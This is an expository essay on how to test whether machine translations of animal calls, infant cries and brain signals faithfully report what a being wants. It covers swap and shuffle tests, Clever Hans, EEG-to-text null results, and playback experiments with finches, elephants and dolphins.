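# Validating machine translations of what nonverbal beings want

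## What it means to translate a want, and how a translation becomes a projection

Machine-learning systems now turn the calls, cries, movements and brain activity of beings that cannot speak into sentences about what those beings want. Companies sell such systems to pet owners, and research groups build them for infants, wild animals and people who cannot speak because of paralysis. A want here is any state that disposes a being to seek or avoid something, whether or not the being feels or shows it. The signal is the system's input, and the report is the sentence it outputs as the being's want. Anyone who reads both French and English can check a translation between them, but nobody can check a cat's report that way, so we need another method to find out whether its content comes from the animal or from the machine.

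PettiChat, which went on sale in 2026, is a device that clips to a pet's collar, picks up the pet's sounds and sends first-person messages to the owner's phone. The journalist Kellie Gormly tried it for a few weeks on GG, an 18-year-old cat, for Cats.com's *PettiChat Pet Translator Review* (2026). One day after dinner, GG was meowing in her feeding room and PettiChat sent a message about affection, but Gormly thought the cat wanted to get out.

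Gormly's version is probably better, since she knew the cat, the time of day and the door, but she was also inferring what GG wanted from the outside. Whether either version is true depends on whether GG's state disposed her to leave, or to stay and rub against somebody. The meow alone cannot settle that. Opening the door and watching what GG does would provide some evidence.

The maker, Pettichat, advertises 94.6% accuracy "in everyday use". Measuring accuracy requires a ground truth, an independent record of the right answer to check each report against, and there is no such record in an ordinary home. The Oddity Central writer Spooky (2026), in *Controversial 'AI-Powered Pet Translator' Boasts a 95% Accurracy Rate*, noted that the company had presented no tests or studies to support the figure. Pettichat had already taken more than 10,000 pre-orders.

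### From want to signal to category to sentence

Between GG's want and the message on the phone lie three steps, and each can fail while the other two work.

To be translated, a want has to produce a signal. A cat can want to leave and keep quiet, or give much the same meow whether it wants food, company or an open door. Even when a signal carries content, its form may vary a great deal. In *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, Moore (2025) gives the example of a person whose family asks where a lost object is. The person may shout "I do not know" word by word, mumble "dunno" or give a nasal grunt, and the family will hear the same answer each time. How much effort the speaker makes depends on motivation and the noise in the room. Human listeners sort speech sounds by the differences that matter to meaning. According to Moore, it is still an open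 question whether animals do the same with their own calls.

That matters for the next step, from signal to category, where software sorts the sound into a class such as "food" or "distress". A classifier may split meows into two acoustic groups that cats themselves do not distinguish. It may also sort by something other than the voice. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) produced this failure on purpose by adding coughs to a collection of emotional speech, but only to the clips labeled "happy". The classifier's score for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the score alone made the flawed classifier look better.

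It also happens by accident. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of soundscapes in an African savanna, changing only how the researchers divided their data raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.70. A random division puts slices of one recording in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier can label a slice correctly by recognising the recording it came from. In a home, the classifier might rely on the sound of a cupboard.

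The category then has to become a sentence, and most of the words are added at this step. PettiChat's maker describes "personality-aware" reasoning by a large language model, a system trained to produce plausible text. According to NDTV, the model is Alibaba Cloud's Qwen. The owner also fills in a profile for each pet. One sample phrase in ChannelNews' *New AI Collar Promises To Decode What Pets Are Really Saying* is "I want those treats". It is hard to see what in a bark could correspond to "those". In HotHardware's *AI Pet Translator*, Zak Killian finds it plausible to guess from pitch and tone whether an animal is angry, hungry or playful, but thinks a specific English sentence "borders on fantasy". The owner sees only the finished sentence, so a sound guess about mood and an invented detail look equally well founded.

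### People, infants and animals

Most locked-in people, who are conscious but almost completely paralyzed, still have language and have lost only the means to express it. There may be an actual sentence in the person's mind for the report to match. Experimenters can also ask questions they already know the answers to, such as what the person's sister is called. If the answers are right well above chance, there is some reason to trust the same channel with a question that only the person can answer.

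Infants have no language yet, so "I'm hungry" doesn't reproduce a sentence that the infant had in mind when crying, and nobody can ask the infant whether the translation is right. Adults share a body plan and a set of needs with infants, which keeps the list of candidate wants short but isn't enough to identify the want behind a given cry.

Animals communicate with signals that humans don't use. The dolphin researcher Stephanie King told The Guardian that talk of "cracking" or "decoding" animal language is misleading, according to bdnews24's *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026). After decades of research, the meaning of most dolphin sounds is still unclear, in part because dolphins do not process sound the way people do, and King would rather understand their communication on its own terms than fit people into it. An English sentence may therefore be a poor translation even of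 a signal that researchers understand well. However, other animals of the same species can respond to these signals, so researchers can run playback experiments, in which they play a call and measure how the listeners respond.

### Faithful reports and projections

A faithful report is one whose content depends on the being's own state and would change if that state changed. A projection is a report whose content comes from the system, its training data or a helper. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the two can look alike:

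P(want | signal) ∝ P(signal | want) × P(want)

The left side is the probability that the being has a certain want, given the signal. P(want), the prior, is how probable that want was before any signal arrived. A system can take it from training data, the time of day or the owner's profile of the pet. P(signal | want), the likelihood, is how often a being with that want gives that signal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system calculates the product for every candidate want and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Of the two factors, only the likelihood depends on what this being has just done.

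Suppose an animal is hungry 60% of the time and calls half the time, whether or not it is hungry. After a call, multiplying the probability of calling in each state by the probability of that state gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "hungry" and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for "not hungry". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 60% and 40%, the same as before the call. A system that always outputs "hungry" will be right 60% of the time without using any information from the call.

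Now suppose the call is informative, and the animal calls in 80% of its hungry moments and 20% of the others. A call raises the probability of hunger from 60% to 0.48/0.56, about 86%, and silence lowers it to 0.12/0.44, about 27%. A system that outputs "hungry" after a call and "not hungry" after silence is right 80% of the time.

To tell the two systems apart, a tester can keep the record of what the animal wanted at each moment but give each system a signal from another moment, picked at random. The system that always outputs "hungry" still scores 60%, because it never used the signal. The other system's score falls from 80% to about 51%. If a system's accuracy does not fall after the swap, it did not come from the signal.

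A system can score high accuracy even if its output never varies. Suppose the animal is hungry 95% of the time and its call is still informative. Even when it is silent, there is an 83% chance that it is hungry, so a system that picks the likelier answer outputs "hungry" every time and scores 95%. That is slightly better than the 94.6% PettiChat advertises. Without the score after a swap, or at least the frequency of each want in the test, a buyer cannot interpret that figure.

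It is also not enough for reports to correlate with the animal's wants. A clock that displays "hungry" at six every evening will agree with many cats on most days, but it will still display "hungry" if a neighbour fed the cat at five. A faithful report is therefore defined by what it would have been had the animal's state been different, and the best tests involve changing that state and then checking the report.

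In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a test similar to the swap on systems that turn EEG, electrical activity measured at the scalp, into text. The recordings came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences, so the correct output was known. They trained and tested the systems on real EEG or on random numbers, in all four combinations. A system built on the language model BART got a word-overlap score of 13.69 when trained and tested on EEG, 13.87 when trained on EEG and tested on random numbers, and 14.22 when trained and tested on random numbers. When one person read a lukewarm verdict on a film, the system trained and tested on EEG produced a fluent sentence about a man's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

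Earlier studies got much higher scores through teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct previous word at every step. Jo and colleagues got about 39 that way, again with or without brain signals. A paralysed user could not supply the correct words, because they are what the system is supposed to find.

A negative result of this kind counts against the system and the test data, but leaves open whether the signal contains any information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison with eight models and could not tell EEG from noise on the old data either. They then made new recordings in which people silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times, and measured how well a numerical summary of the EEG matched a numerical summary of the sentence. One model reached a correlation of 14.92% with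 EEG and 5.96% with noise. The signal therefore seems to carry some information about the sentence, but a match this weak is far from a readable message.

The swap can't show which part of the audio a classifier uses. The classifier that had learned to detect coughs would pass even though it ignores the voice, because its score would fall if someone gave it the wrong clips. To find out which part of the situation a report depends on, an experimenter has to change the parts one at a time, as in the classic demonstration with a horse.

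### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds came to a courtyard in Berlin to watch a trotting horse named Hans answer questions asked in German by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him. Hans seemed to add, read, spell and know the calendar. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none, and many people took this as a ruling that the horse could think.

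In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that followed, some of which varied what the questioner knew. When Pfungst and his colleagues showed Hans a number on a card, 98% of his 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 were right if none of the people present could see the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answers.

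Other experiments varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 where he could. Earlier trials had used smaller blinders, which von Osten preferred. In more than a third of those trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered correctly in 72% of these uncertain cases. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, so he thought his experiment showed that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

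Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20. In the laboratory he then played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn thought of a number. All but two made the same jerk, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed it.

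Onlookers had read character into the horse's tapping. If the questioner's head jerked a moment late, the hoof was already rising for another tap and had to swing back, and people thought the horse was unsure of his answer. They took an energetic last tap with the other foot as a sign of conviction, but both movements depended on the questioner's posture.

None of this required anyone to cheat. When the first blinder tests failed, von Osten was astonished and flew into a rage at the horse, but the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as before. He later forbade further experiments. The sincerity of an owner, parent or carer is therefore weak evidence that a report is faithful. The failure of sharp-eyed observers to see a cue is also weak evidence, since circus professionals had watched Hans and missed it.

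Later blinded tests, like Pfungst's, separate what the being knows from what the person beside it knows. The message-passing test does this by showing a nonspeaking person something the helper cannot see. Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew about 200 words, passed a test of this kind. Psychologists kept his owner in a different room from the objects, and Rico fetched 37 of 40 correctly.

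Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for a model's success through features unrelated to its task. For example, a model can predict a dementia diagnosis from the recording conditions alone.

### The main views

Researchers disagree about what evidence shows that a translation is correct. Some hold that a translation can be validated without going back to the animals, if its segments make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one. Others accept a translation only when the animals respond to a played-back signal as the translation predicts. Another group sets calls aside and measures how much effort, time or loss a being will accept to get or avoid something. For nonspeaking people who write with a helper's support, researchers disagree about whether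 a test that hides the correct answer from the helper reveals the true author or makes capable writers fail. Some also doubt that a being without language has any want exact enough for an English sentence to state correctly.

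## The view that the translation alone can be tested

Nobody can ask a sperm whale whether a translation is right. Researchers could play sounds to whales and watch what they do, but that is expensive and can disturb the animals. Some think the English output alone could be enough to test a translator. If whales communicate about enough things, a wrong translator should sooner or later turn their calls into English that makes no sense. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out when this could succeed in principle in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. Three of them, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), then proposed a practical test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*. Project CETI, which records sperm whales off Dominica in the hope of understanding them, funded both papers.

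### Translating without examples

Most translation software learns from sentences paired with their translations. Unsupervised translation uses only separate collections of text in the two languages. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only one sentence in each language names the same animal twice, so *siarc* probably means "shark". *Eog* occurs with *siarc*, so it means "salmon", and *bennog* must then mean "herring".

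Whales presumably don't discuss smartphones, so ordinary English text is a poor guide to what they communicate about. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a prior, which gives every English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation and has the same role as P(want) in Bayes' rule. A language model can supply this prior. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". With "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence became more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger sentence.

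The method then looks for the translator whose output is most plausible overall. Given m recorded texts x₁ to xₘ, it picks the translator f with the smallest value of

Σ log(1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)))

where ρ is the prior. Each implausible translation adds a large penalty to the sum.

The method needs several assumptions. There must be a right translation, which Goldwasser and colleagues define as the output of an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and whale, although philosophers dispute whether a single right translation exists. The mermaid's translator must be among the candidates, and the prior must give each of its translations a probability above zero. Different calls must also get different translations. Otherwise, the method could select a translator that turns every call into "Hello", much like the system that always outputs "hungry".

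Under these assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved limits on the error in two simplified models of language. In one of them, a language consists of facts about pairs of things, such as which animal eats which. With 99% probability, the share of wrong translations is at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

times a constant. Here n is the number of things that English can name, r is the number that the whales can name, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. The agreement between the two languages about these facts is α, which runs from 0 to 1.

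More recordings (a larger m) shrink only the part with the square root. The rest shrinks if the languages agree more or if there are more facts about each thing. A rich language is easier to translate than a poor one because a wrong translator can contradict more facts. The other model assumes no structure in the whales' language, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Translating a richer language takes less common ground in this model too. These results are about how much information translation requires, and a computer might still need an impossibly long time to find the best translator.

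Goldwasser and colleagues also give an example of how a wrong translator gets caught. A whale reports that it is just back from the reef, then that there were a lot of sea turtles at the reef. A translator wrongly renders the first "reef" as "ocean basin". On its own, that turn is as likely as the correct one. But when the next turn mentions turtles at the reef, the whole text becomes about 10,000 times less likely than the correct translation. If the translator writes "ocean basin" in both turns, they fit together, but the text is still about 1,000 times less likely than the correct translation, presumably because sea turtles don't live in deep ocean basins. The translator could replace the turtles too, but then it would have to change its translations of whatever the whales communicate about turtles on other days.

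In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried unsupervised translation on codes whose meaning they could check. One AI agent saw an image and sent six symbols to another agent, which had to pick out that image from ten. Trained pairs developed their own codes and succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a translation system on the messages and a separate collection of English image captions, and compared its output with captions people had written for the same images. The translations scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100, while translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The translations generally captured the main object or theme but missed finer details, and sometimes added something that was not there, such as "and a mouse".

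The gap between 0.07 and 9 is less impressive than it looks, because captions resemble one another. A system that ignored the messages and wrote typical captions could probably beat 0.07 too. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different image, as in the swap test, would better show how much came from the message. Agents that had to distinguish similar things, such as a giraffe and a cow, used the most varied messages, but their translations scored lowest.

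### The shuffle test

A language model that handles a language poorly will often produce a translation anyway. Paradise and colleagues gave OpenAI models a Wikipedia article to translate. It was about a disused railway line in Patna and was written in Santali, a language of eastern India. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on tribal children who learn courage from wild animals, and GPT-4 produced a tract on the Sarna religion that included census figures. Someone who couldn't read Santali might have accepted either translation.

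Having another model rate the English does not solve this. When a model rated translations of whole articles without a correct version for comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5. More than 94% of the translations by both models got at least 90 points out of 100. Many of those by GPT-4o-mini got 0 when a model compared them with the English article.

The shuffle test uses the order of the translated segments instead. The tester cuts a recording into segments, for example one for each animal's turn in an exchange, and the translator gets each segment alone. A language model then judges which version of the translated exchange makes more sense, the one in the original order or one in a random order. The tester repeats this with other random orders and calculates how often the original wins. Because some models tend to pick whichever version comes first, the model judges each pair twice,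 with the versions swapped the second time.

Translating the segments separately is essential because a model that has the whole exchange can make up a coherent story for it. A model that gets one turn at a time can't fit its inventions to the other turns, so if the translations still make more sense in the original order, some information about that order must have come from the signals.

When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article paragraph by paragraph, the topic went from forest fires to a revolt against the British and ended with two fables, one about a crow and one about a tiger. GPT-4's translation went from a famine to the International Day of the Disappeared, then to dreams, and later to a flag festival at which people who break the rules turn into turtles. GPT-5's translation was about the railway in all six paragraphs.

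As a loss, where lower is better, the result for one exchange is

L(f) = 1 − average of J(π) over the random orders π

J(π) is 1 if the judge prefers the original to the order π both times, ½ if only once, and 0 if never. A loss of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5.

Suppose a translator turns three calls into "Which way is the food?", "To the left, past the reef" and "Then I'll turn left". Three turns have six possible orders, so the judge compares the original with the other five, twice each. If the judge picks the original both times against four of them and once against the fifth, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/5 = 0.9 and the loss is 0.1. If a translator made up an unrelated sentence for each call, the judge would have no basis for preferring the original order, and the loss would be close to 0.5.

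### Results on human and invented languages

Paradise and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models on translating human languages, so that they could check the results against English versions. They used no animal data. They took ten articles that also existed in English from each of ten small Wikipedias in different languages, and had the models translate the first six paragraphs one at a time. GPT-5 then judged the original paragraph order against ten random orders for each article. On untranslated English paragraphs, it picked the original order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

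They then compared the shuffle scores with conventional scores, for which GPT-4 rated each translation against the English article. Across all 1,500 article-translator pairs, the correlation was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. When they averaged the scores for each translator, the correlation across translators was 0.96. Across languages it was 0.86.

Averaging removes noise, and there was a lot of it because the English articles were often not direct translations of the others. The high figures are encouraging for a laboratory that wants to rank translators, but the 0.54 is more relevant to whether one particular translation is right.

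For a harder test, GPT-5 invented ten languages for alien species. The creatures of one species split into as many as 64 pieces of stone and converse through tremors in the ground. Each segment was now a single sentence, and the judge found the original order of the English versions 94% of the time. The correlation with conventional scores was 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages.

The translators had a lot of help with these strange languages, because each prompt included tens of thousands of characters describing the language and its speakers, with grammar and vocabulary. Nobody has such a description for sperm whales. GPT-5 also invented the languages, translated them and judged the translations.

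A more important limit is that the experiments may have contained mainly one kind of mistake. The Santali examples suggest that weak translators mostly failed because they did not know the language and made up something new for each segment, which the shuffle test is designed to catch. High correlations on these data are little evidence that the test would also catch a translator that knows the structure of a language but has some of the meanings wrong.

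### Recordings compared with experiments

Researchers would not necessarily learn faster by experimenting on whales than by listening to them. Choosing the questions does help enormously in some problems. To find the temperature at which somebody starts to call water warm, one can ask about 20 degrees, then 25 or 15 depending on the answer, and quickly narrow the range. But Paradise and colleagues point out that this advantage does not carry over even to simple problems with two dimensions.

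They also proved a limit on what experiments could add. Suppose researchers have |F| candidate translators and pick the one with the lowest average loss on m recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on new recordings is higher than that of the best candidate by no more than

√(2 ln(|F|/δ) / m)

Experiments can't find a candidate with a lower loss than the best one, so this gap is also the most they could gain. Recordings are cheap, so m can be very large. In Paradise and colleagues' example, an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, and the gap is about 0.05.

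Suppose a family has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, each needing 1,000 bits to describe, and δ is 1%. Reducing the gap to 0.05 then takes about 558,000 recordings. If a recording costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, these cost as much as 233 experiments.

The guarantee applies to whatever loss the researchers chose. If they chose the shuffle loss, they can expect to find a translator that scores nearly as well as the best candidate, but that translator may still be wrong about what the whales want. Paradise and colleagues list exceptions where interaction may be especially useful, including fine distinctions and counterfactuals. That is a large concession for anyone who needs faithful reports, because faithfulness is counterfactual in that the report has to change if the animal's state changes.

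### Wrong translators that pass and right ones that fail

Paradise and colleagues describe one way a wrong translator could get a perfect score. If every segment began with a number, in increasing order, a translator could translate the numbers correctly and make up everything else. They answer that anyone who read the translations would notice.

That works for numbers, but other things also change steadily during a recording. A whale that swims towards the microphone will sound louder and louder. A translator might turn quiet clicks into "I'm getting hungry", louder ones into "I'm very hungry" and the loudest into "I have to eat now". The judge would easily find the original order, and a human reader might find nothing wrong, although the reports depend on the whale's distance from the microphone. Like the classifier that learned to detect coughs, this translator uses the recording but relies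 on the wrong feature of it.

Details can also be wrong without affecting the order. In GPT-5's paragraph-by-paragraph translation of the railway article, the minister has two new roads laid in 1962–63 because of the "Naga movement". In its translation of the whole article at once, the minister renews the railway line, as in the English version.

A perfect translator can also fail the test. If a bird gives the same alarm call three times, the right translation may be "hawk, hawk, hawk", and no judge can tell the original order of three identical words from a shuffled one, so the loss will be about 0.5. An infant who cries from hunger and three hours later from cold gives the judge little more evidence of order. Paradise and colleagues make their claim only for sufficiently complex languages, which excludes many of the signals that pet owners and parents want translated. When a translator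 scores at chance, the test doesn't show whether the translator is bad or the calls are simple.

The most serious objection is that a translator could swap two meanings everywhere. If it exchanges "left" and "right", the whales' conversation becomes "Which way is the food?", "To the right, past the reef" and "Then I'll turn right". This is as coherent as before, and the shuffle loss stays at 0.1. Goldwasser and colleagues give the same example and write that some such ambiguities need supervision, meaning examples with known translations. They also imagine two beings who talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural.

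They can reply from their theory that most swaps will clash with some known fact, as the basin did with the turtles. But the shuffle test doesn't use that evidence, because it only compares a translation with rearrangements of itself, and "At the basin, there were a lot of sea turtles" follows "I just returned from the ocean basin" well. A tester could also check how plausible the content is. This would catch some swaps, but it would reward a translator for reporting what people already believe about whales. For example, a made-up remark about squid would score well because sperm whales are known to eat squid.

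More recordings might not settle the matter. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) studied a similar problem, in which a computer has to match two sets of colours using only the similarities within each set. For nine hues spaced evenly around a circle, turning the circle by one step leaves all the similarities unchanged, so nothing in the data distinguishes the right match from the wrong ones. Searching 64 times as long hardly changed the result. With nine irregularly spaced points, the computer found the right match every time.

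Something similar can happen inside a language model. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a model learned addition in two languages but represented the same number differently in each, because several ways of pairing the numbers fitted addition equally well. Other relations between the numbers can rule out the wrong pairings. This supports Goldwasser and colleagues' view that a richer language is easier to translate, if the additional content distinguishes the two meanings.

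Perfect symmetry is also rare. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) proves that two models of the same data can be matched in only one correct way if and only if the data have no symmetry, and that a tiny irregularity can be enough to break a symmetry. A whale language full of irregular facts might therefore fit English in only one way. However, the proof requires both models to describe the same data, and whale calls and English texts are largely about different things. Even if there is a unique best match, the irregularity that makes it unique may be too small to detect in researchers' recordings.

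Paradise and colleagues' framework also allows for observations, such as where the whales were or whether they were feeding. Such observations could reveal the swap of left and right. If whales keep turning left after an exchange that the translator renders as "Then I'll turn right", the translator probably has the two words the wrong way round. Observing the whales is much less intrusive than playing sounds to them, but the test then no longer relies on the English alone.

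Wants are harder to identify in this way than directions. If the whales in a group always feed together, then "I want to eat" and "I want to stay with the others" predict the same movements, and the translations will fit every recording even if the translator confuses the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find or create a situation where the food is in one place and the group is in another.

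## The view that the animals must confirm the translation

Many biologists would want an animal's behaviour to confirm a translation of its calls, even if the English makes sense. If a pattern of clicks means "there is food to the left", whales that hear it should turn left more often than whales that hear a different pattern. Whales are the only fluent listeners available, so on this view their behaviour is the closest thing to a ground truth.

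The usual test of a translation is a playback experiment. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz, 2025) describes it as the second of two steps. Researchers first observe which events go with a call and what other animals do after it. Then they play a recording of the call when none of those events is happening. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear another monkey's eagle call. If they also look up when they hear a recording and there is no eagle, the call alone was enough to make them look up.

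### The Doctor Dolittle criteria

In 2023, Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University set out what a machine would have to do to count as talking with animals. They named the challenge after Doctor Dolittle, a children's book hero who learns the language of birds. ScienceAlert lists their three criteria. The machine has to use the animal's own signals, not ones the animal has learned from people, and use them in a variety of situations, not only in courtship or danger. The animal also has to respond measurably "as if it were communicating with a conspecific", a member of its own species.

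A robotic honeybee meets the first and third criteria. It performs the waggle dance, which bees use to direct each other to food, and real bees fly to the place it indicates. But the dance works only for this purpose, so nobody can use it to ask a bee what it wants. The robot also may not reproduce the whole signal. In Advanced Science News' *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (2023), Yovel suggests that bees might also pay attention to each other's electric fields, and that the robot might have recruited more bees if it had produced one.

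The robot also shows that a correct response tells us little about how to word the translation. "There is food over there", "Follow these directions" and "I want you to go there" all predict the same flight. That flight confirms that the dance gives a location, but it doesn't show which of the three translations is right.

Since 2025, the Jeremy Coller Foundation and Tel Aviv University have awarded an annual $100,000 prize for progress on the challenge, with Yovel as chair. According to *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (Jeremy Coller Foundation, 2026), entrants must use non-invasive methods, demonstrate communication in more than one context using the animal's own signals, and show a measurable response. The response no longer has to be the one the animal would give to its own kind. The grand prize, a $10 million investment or $500,000 in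 cash, restores a stricter form of that condition by requiring an animal to communicate with the researchers without recognising that they are human.

The looser rule made a difference in June 2026, when Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, won the annual prize. The birds in her experiment responded by pecking a button, which is not how finches respond to each other.

### Zebra finches that sort their own calls

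Zebra finches are small, sociable songbirds from Australia. Elie spent years recording their calls, along with what the caller was doing and how other birds reacted, and sorted the calls into 11 types, including calls for hunger, alarm, aggression and distress. In a study published in *Science* in September 2025, Elie, Frédéric Theunissen and colleagues tested whether the birds would sort the calls the same way a human observer had.

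Twelve adult finches took part. Each day, the researchers chose one of the 11 call types to reward. A bird heard a six-second sequence of calls of one type, and got seeds if it let a sequence of the rewarded type play to the end. It could also peck a button to cut a sequence short and start another, so the best strategy was to sit through the rewarded calls and skip the rest.

The calls came from a collection of about 8,000 made by more than 30 birds. The same recording rarely played twice, so memorising them would not have helped. Over 73,329 trials, the finches recognised each of the 11 call types more often than chance, according to *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025).

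Elie took this to mean that the birds agreed with her categories. The correct answers alone are weak evidence for this, because a finch rewarded with seeds can probably learn to separate any two groups of sounds that differ enough, including groups that mean nothing to it. A further test, in which the researchers reversed the rule for calls from new birds, is more informative. The finches at first kept following the old rule and adapted only slowly, treating a stranger's call as the same kind of call even when this no longer got them seeds.

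The birds' mistakes are even better evidence. The researchers used a classifier to map how similar the call types sound, and made a second map from the birds' choices. If finches relied on sound alone, they should confuse the types that are close together on the first map.

Finches exchange a soft call, the "tet", when they are near each other. When they are out of sight, they use the distance call, a loud honk from females and "pitchiou" from males. Both calls keep birds in contact, but they sound very different. The alarm call, a repeated "thuk", sounds much like the tet. If the tet is the rewarded call, a bird that goes by sound should often sit through alarm calls by mistake and easily skip distance calls. But finches sometimes confused the two contact calls and seldom confused the tet with the alarm. Salis and colleagues report that, across all the calls, similarity of meaning explained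 the errors better than acoustic distance did.

The researchers had not taught the birds to make these mistakes. They had put the tet and the distance call in separate categories, so a bird lost time or seeds whenever it confused the two. The difficulty of telling the calls apart must have come from the finches themselves, either from a lifetime of using the calls or from the way their brains process them. This also partly meets a requirement in Yovel and Rechavi's essay. *Hacking animal communication with AI* (2023) explains that they object to training animals to respond, because the results then depend on the training. The finches pecked because they had been trained to, but that training doesn't explain which calls they confused.

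The argument depends on how the researchers measured sound. Finches may hear features that the software misses, and two calls far apart on the acoustic map may sound similar to a finch. *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, a study of finches' brain responses, mentions this possibility. It found that the responses matched call types based on behaviour better than groups based on acoustics alone. This finding fits the later experiment but has the same weakness.

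Some pairs of calls are also better evidence than others. Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches' vocabulary* gives aggression and distress as an example of similar meanings that the birds confused. But Elie told the magazine that her algorithm, which had only the sound, could not always tell those two apart either. The birds may have confused them because they sound alike, so the two contact calls are a much better example.

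"Meaning" here stands for the situations in which finches use a call. Elie concludes that the birds have a "mental representation of the meaning", and Theunissen says the experiment shows "indirectly" that they understand their calls. But perhaps both contact calls simply make a finch stop and listen for its companions, which keeps it from pecking. That would produce the same errors even if the bird had no thought of an absent companion. Either way, the two calls have something in common for the finches themselves, which no one can say of the categories in most translation software.

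However, the experiment tested listeners, and a report of a want is about the caller. A finch that sits through hunger calls to get seeds has shown that it recognises them. The evidence that the caller was hungry comes from Elie's observations when the call was recorded. The birds also haven't confirmed the wording of any translation. Elie paraphrases an exchange of tets as "Are you here? I'm here. You're here!" The finches' errors support placing the tet close to the distance call, but the birds would have made the same errors if she had written "Stay near me".

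### Playing calls to wild animals

A playback in the wild needs no seeds or buttons. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (2024), Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues used one to test whether elephants call each other by something like a name. They first trained a classifier to predict which elephant a rumble was addressed to. It was right for 27.5% of 437 calls, compared with 8% when the researchers scrambled the acoustic measurements, a check much like the swap test.

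They then played two rumbles to each of 17 wild elephants. Both came from the same caller, who had addressed one to the elephant being tested and the other to another elephant. The elephants approached the speaker sooner after the rumble addressed to them, called back sooner, and made about 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant called eight times and walked up to the speaker after the rumble addressed to her, but called only once and stayed where she was after the other. Only one elephant clearly responded more strongly to the rumble meant for another elephant.

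The voice was the same both times, so recognising a friend's voice can't explain the difference. It is less clear that the rumbles contain names. When Pardo and colleagues trained the classifier on some callers and tested it on others, it got 1.1% right, no better than chance. Yovel told National Geographic that a sound should count as a name only if more than one caller uses it, and that fewer than 500 calls is a very small sample for such a study. In the same article, Pardo suggests that different elephants may use similar but distinct labels for the same individual, as people do with Liz, Elizabeth and Ellie. In The Conversation, the researchers say they are still not sure where in a rumble the name is.

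Even if the names are real, a translator can use them only to identify whom the caller is addressing, not what the caller wants. The caller may have wanted the other elephant to come, or only to know where she was. An elephant that walks towards the loudspeaker and rumbles back could be responding to either request, so her response doesn't show which translation is correct.

Dolphins have signature whistles, which work rather like names, but they also make whistles that many individuals share. The marine biologist Laela Sayigh and her team study these shared whistles in a community of 170 bottlenose dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, and won the first Coller Dolittle Prize for this work. *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* identifies 22 shared types. At least 25 dolphins have made the type called NSWA, and at least 35 have made NSWB.

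When the team played NSWA to free-swimming dolphins, most of the responses were negative, which suggests that it is an alarm. Responses to NSWB varied, which the team takes as support for the idea that it is a "query", a whistle for something unexpected. A different result could have contradicted the alarm reading, but the query reading is harder to test because almost any mixture of responses would fit it. How loud the playback was when it reached the dolphins also affected how strongly they responded, so a quiet alarm might look like a weaker message.

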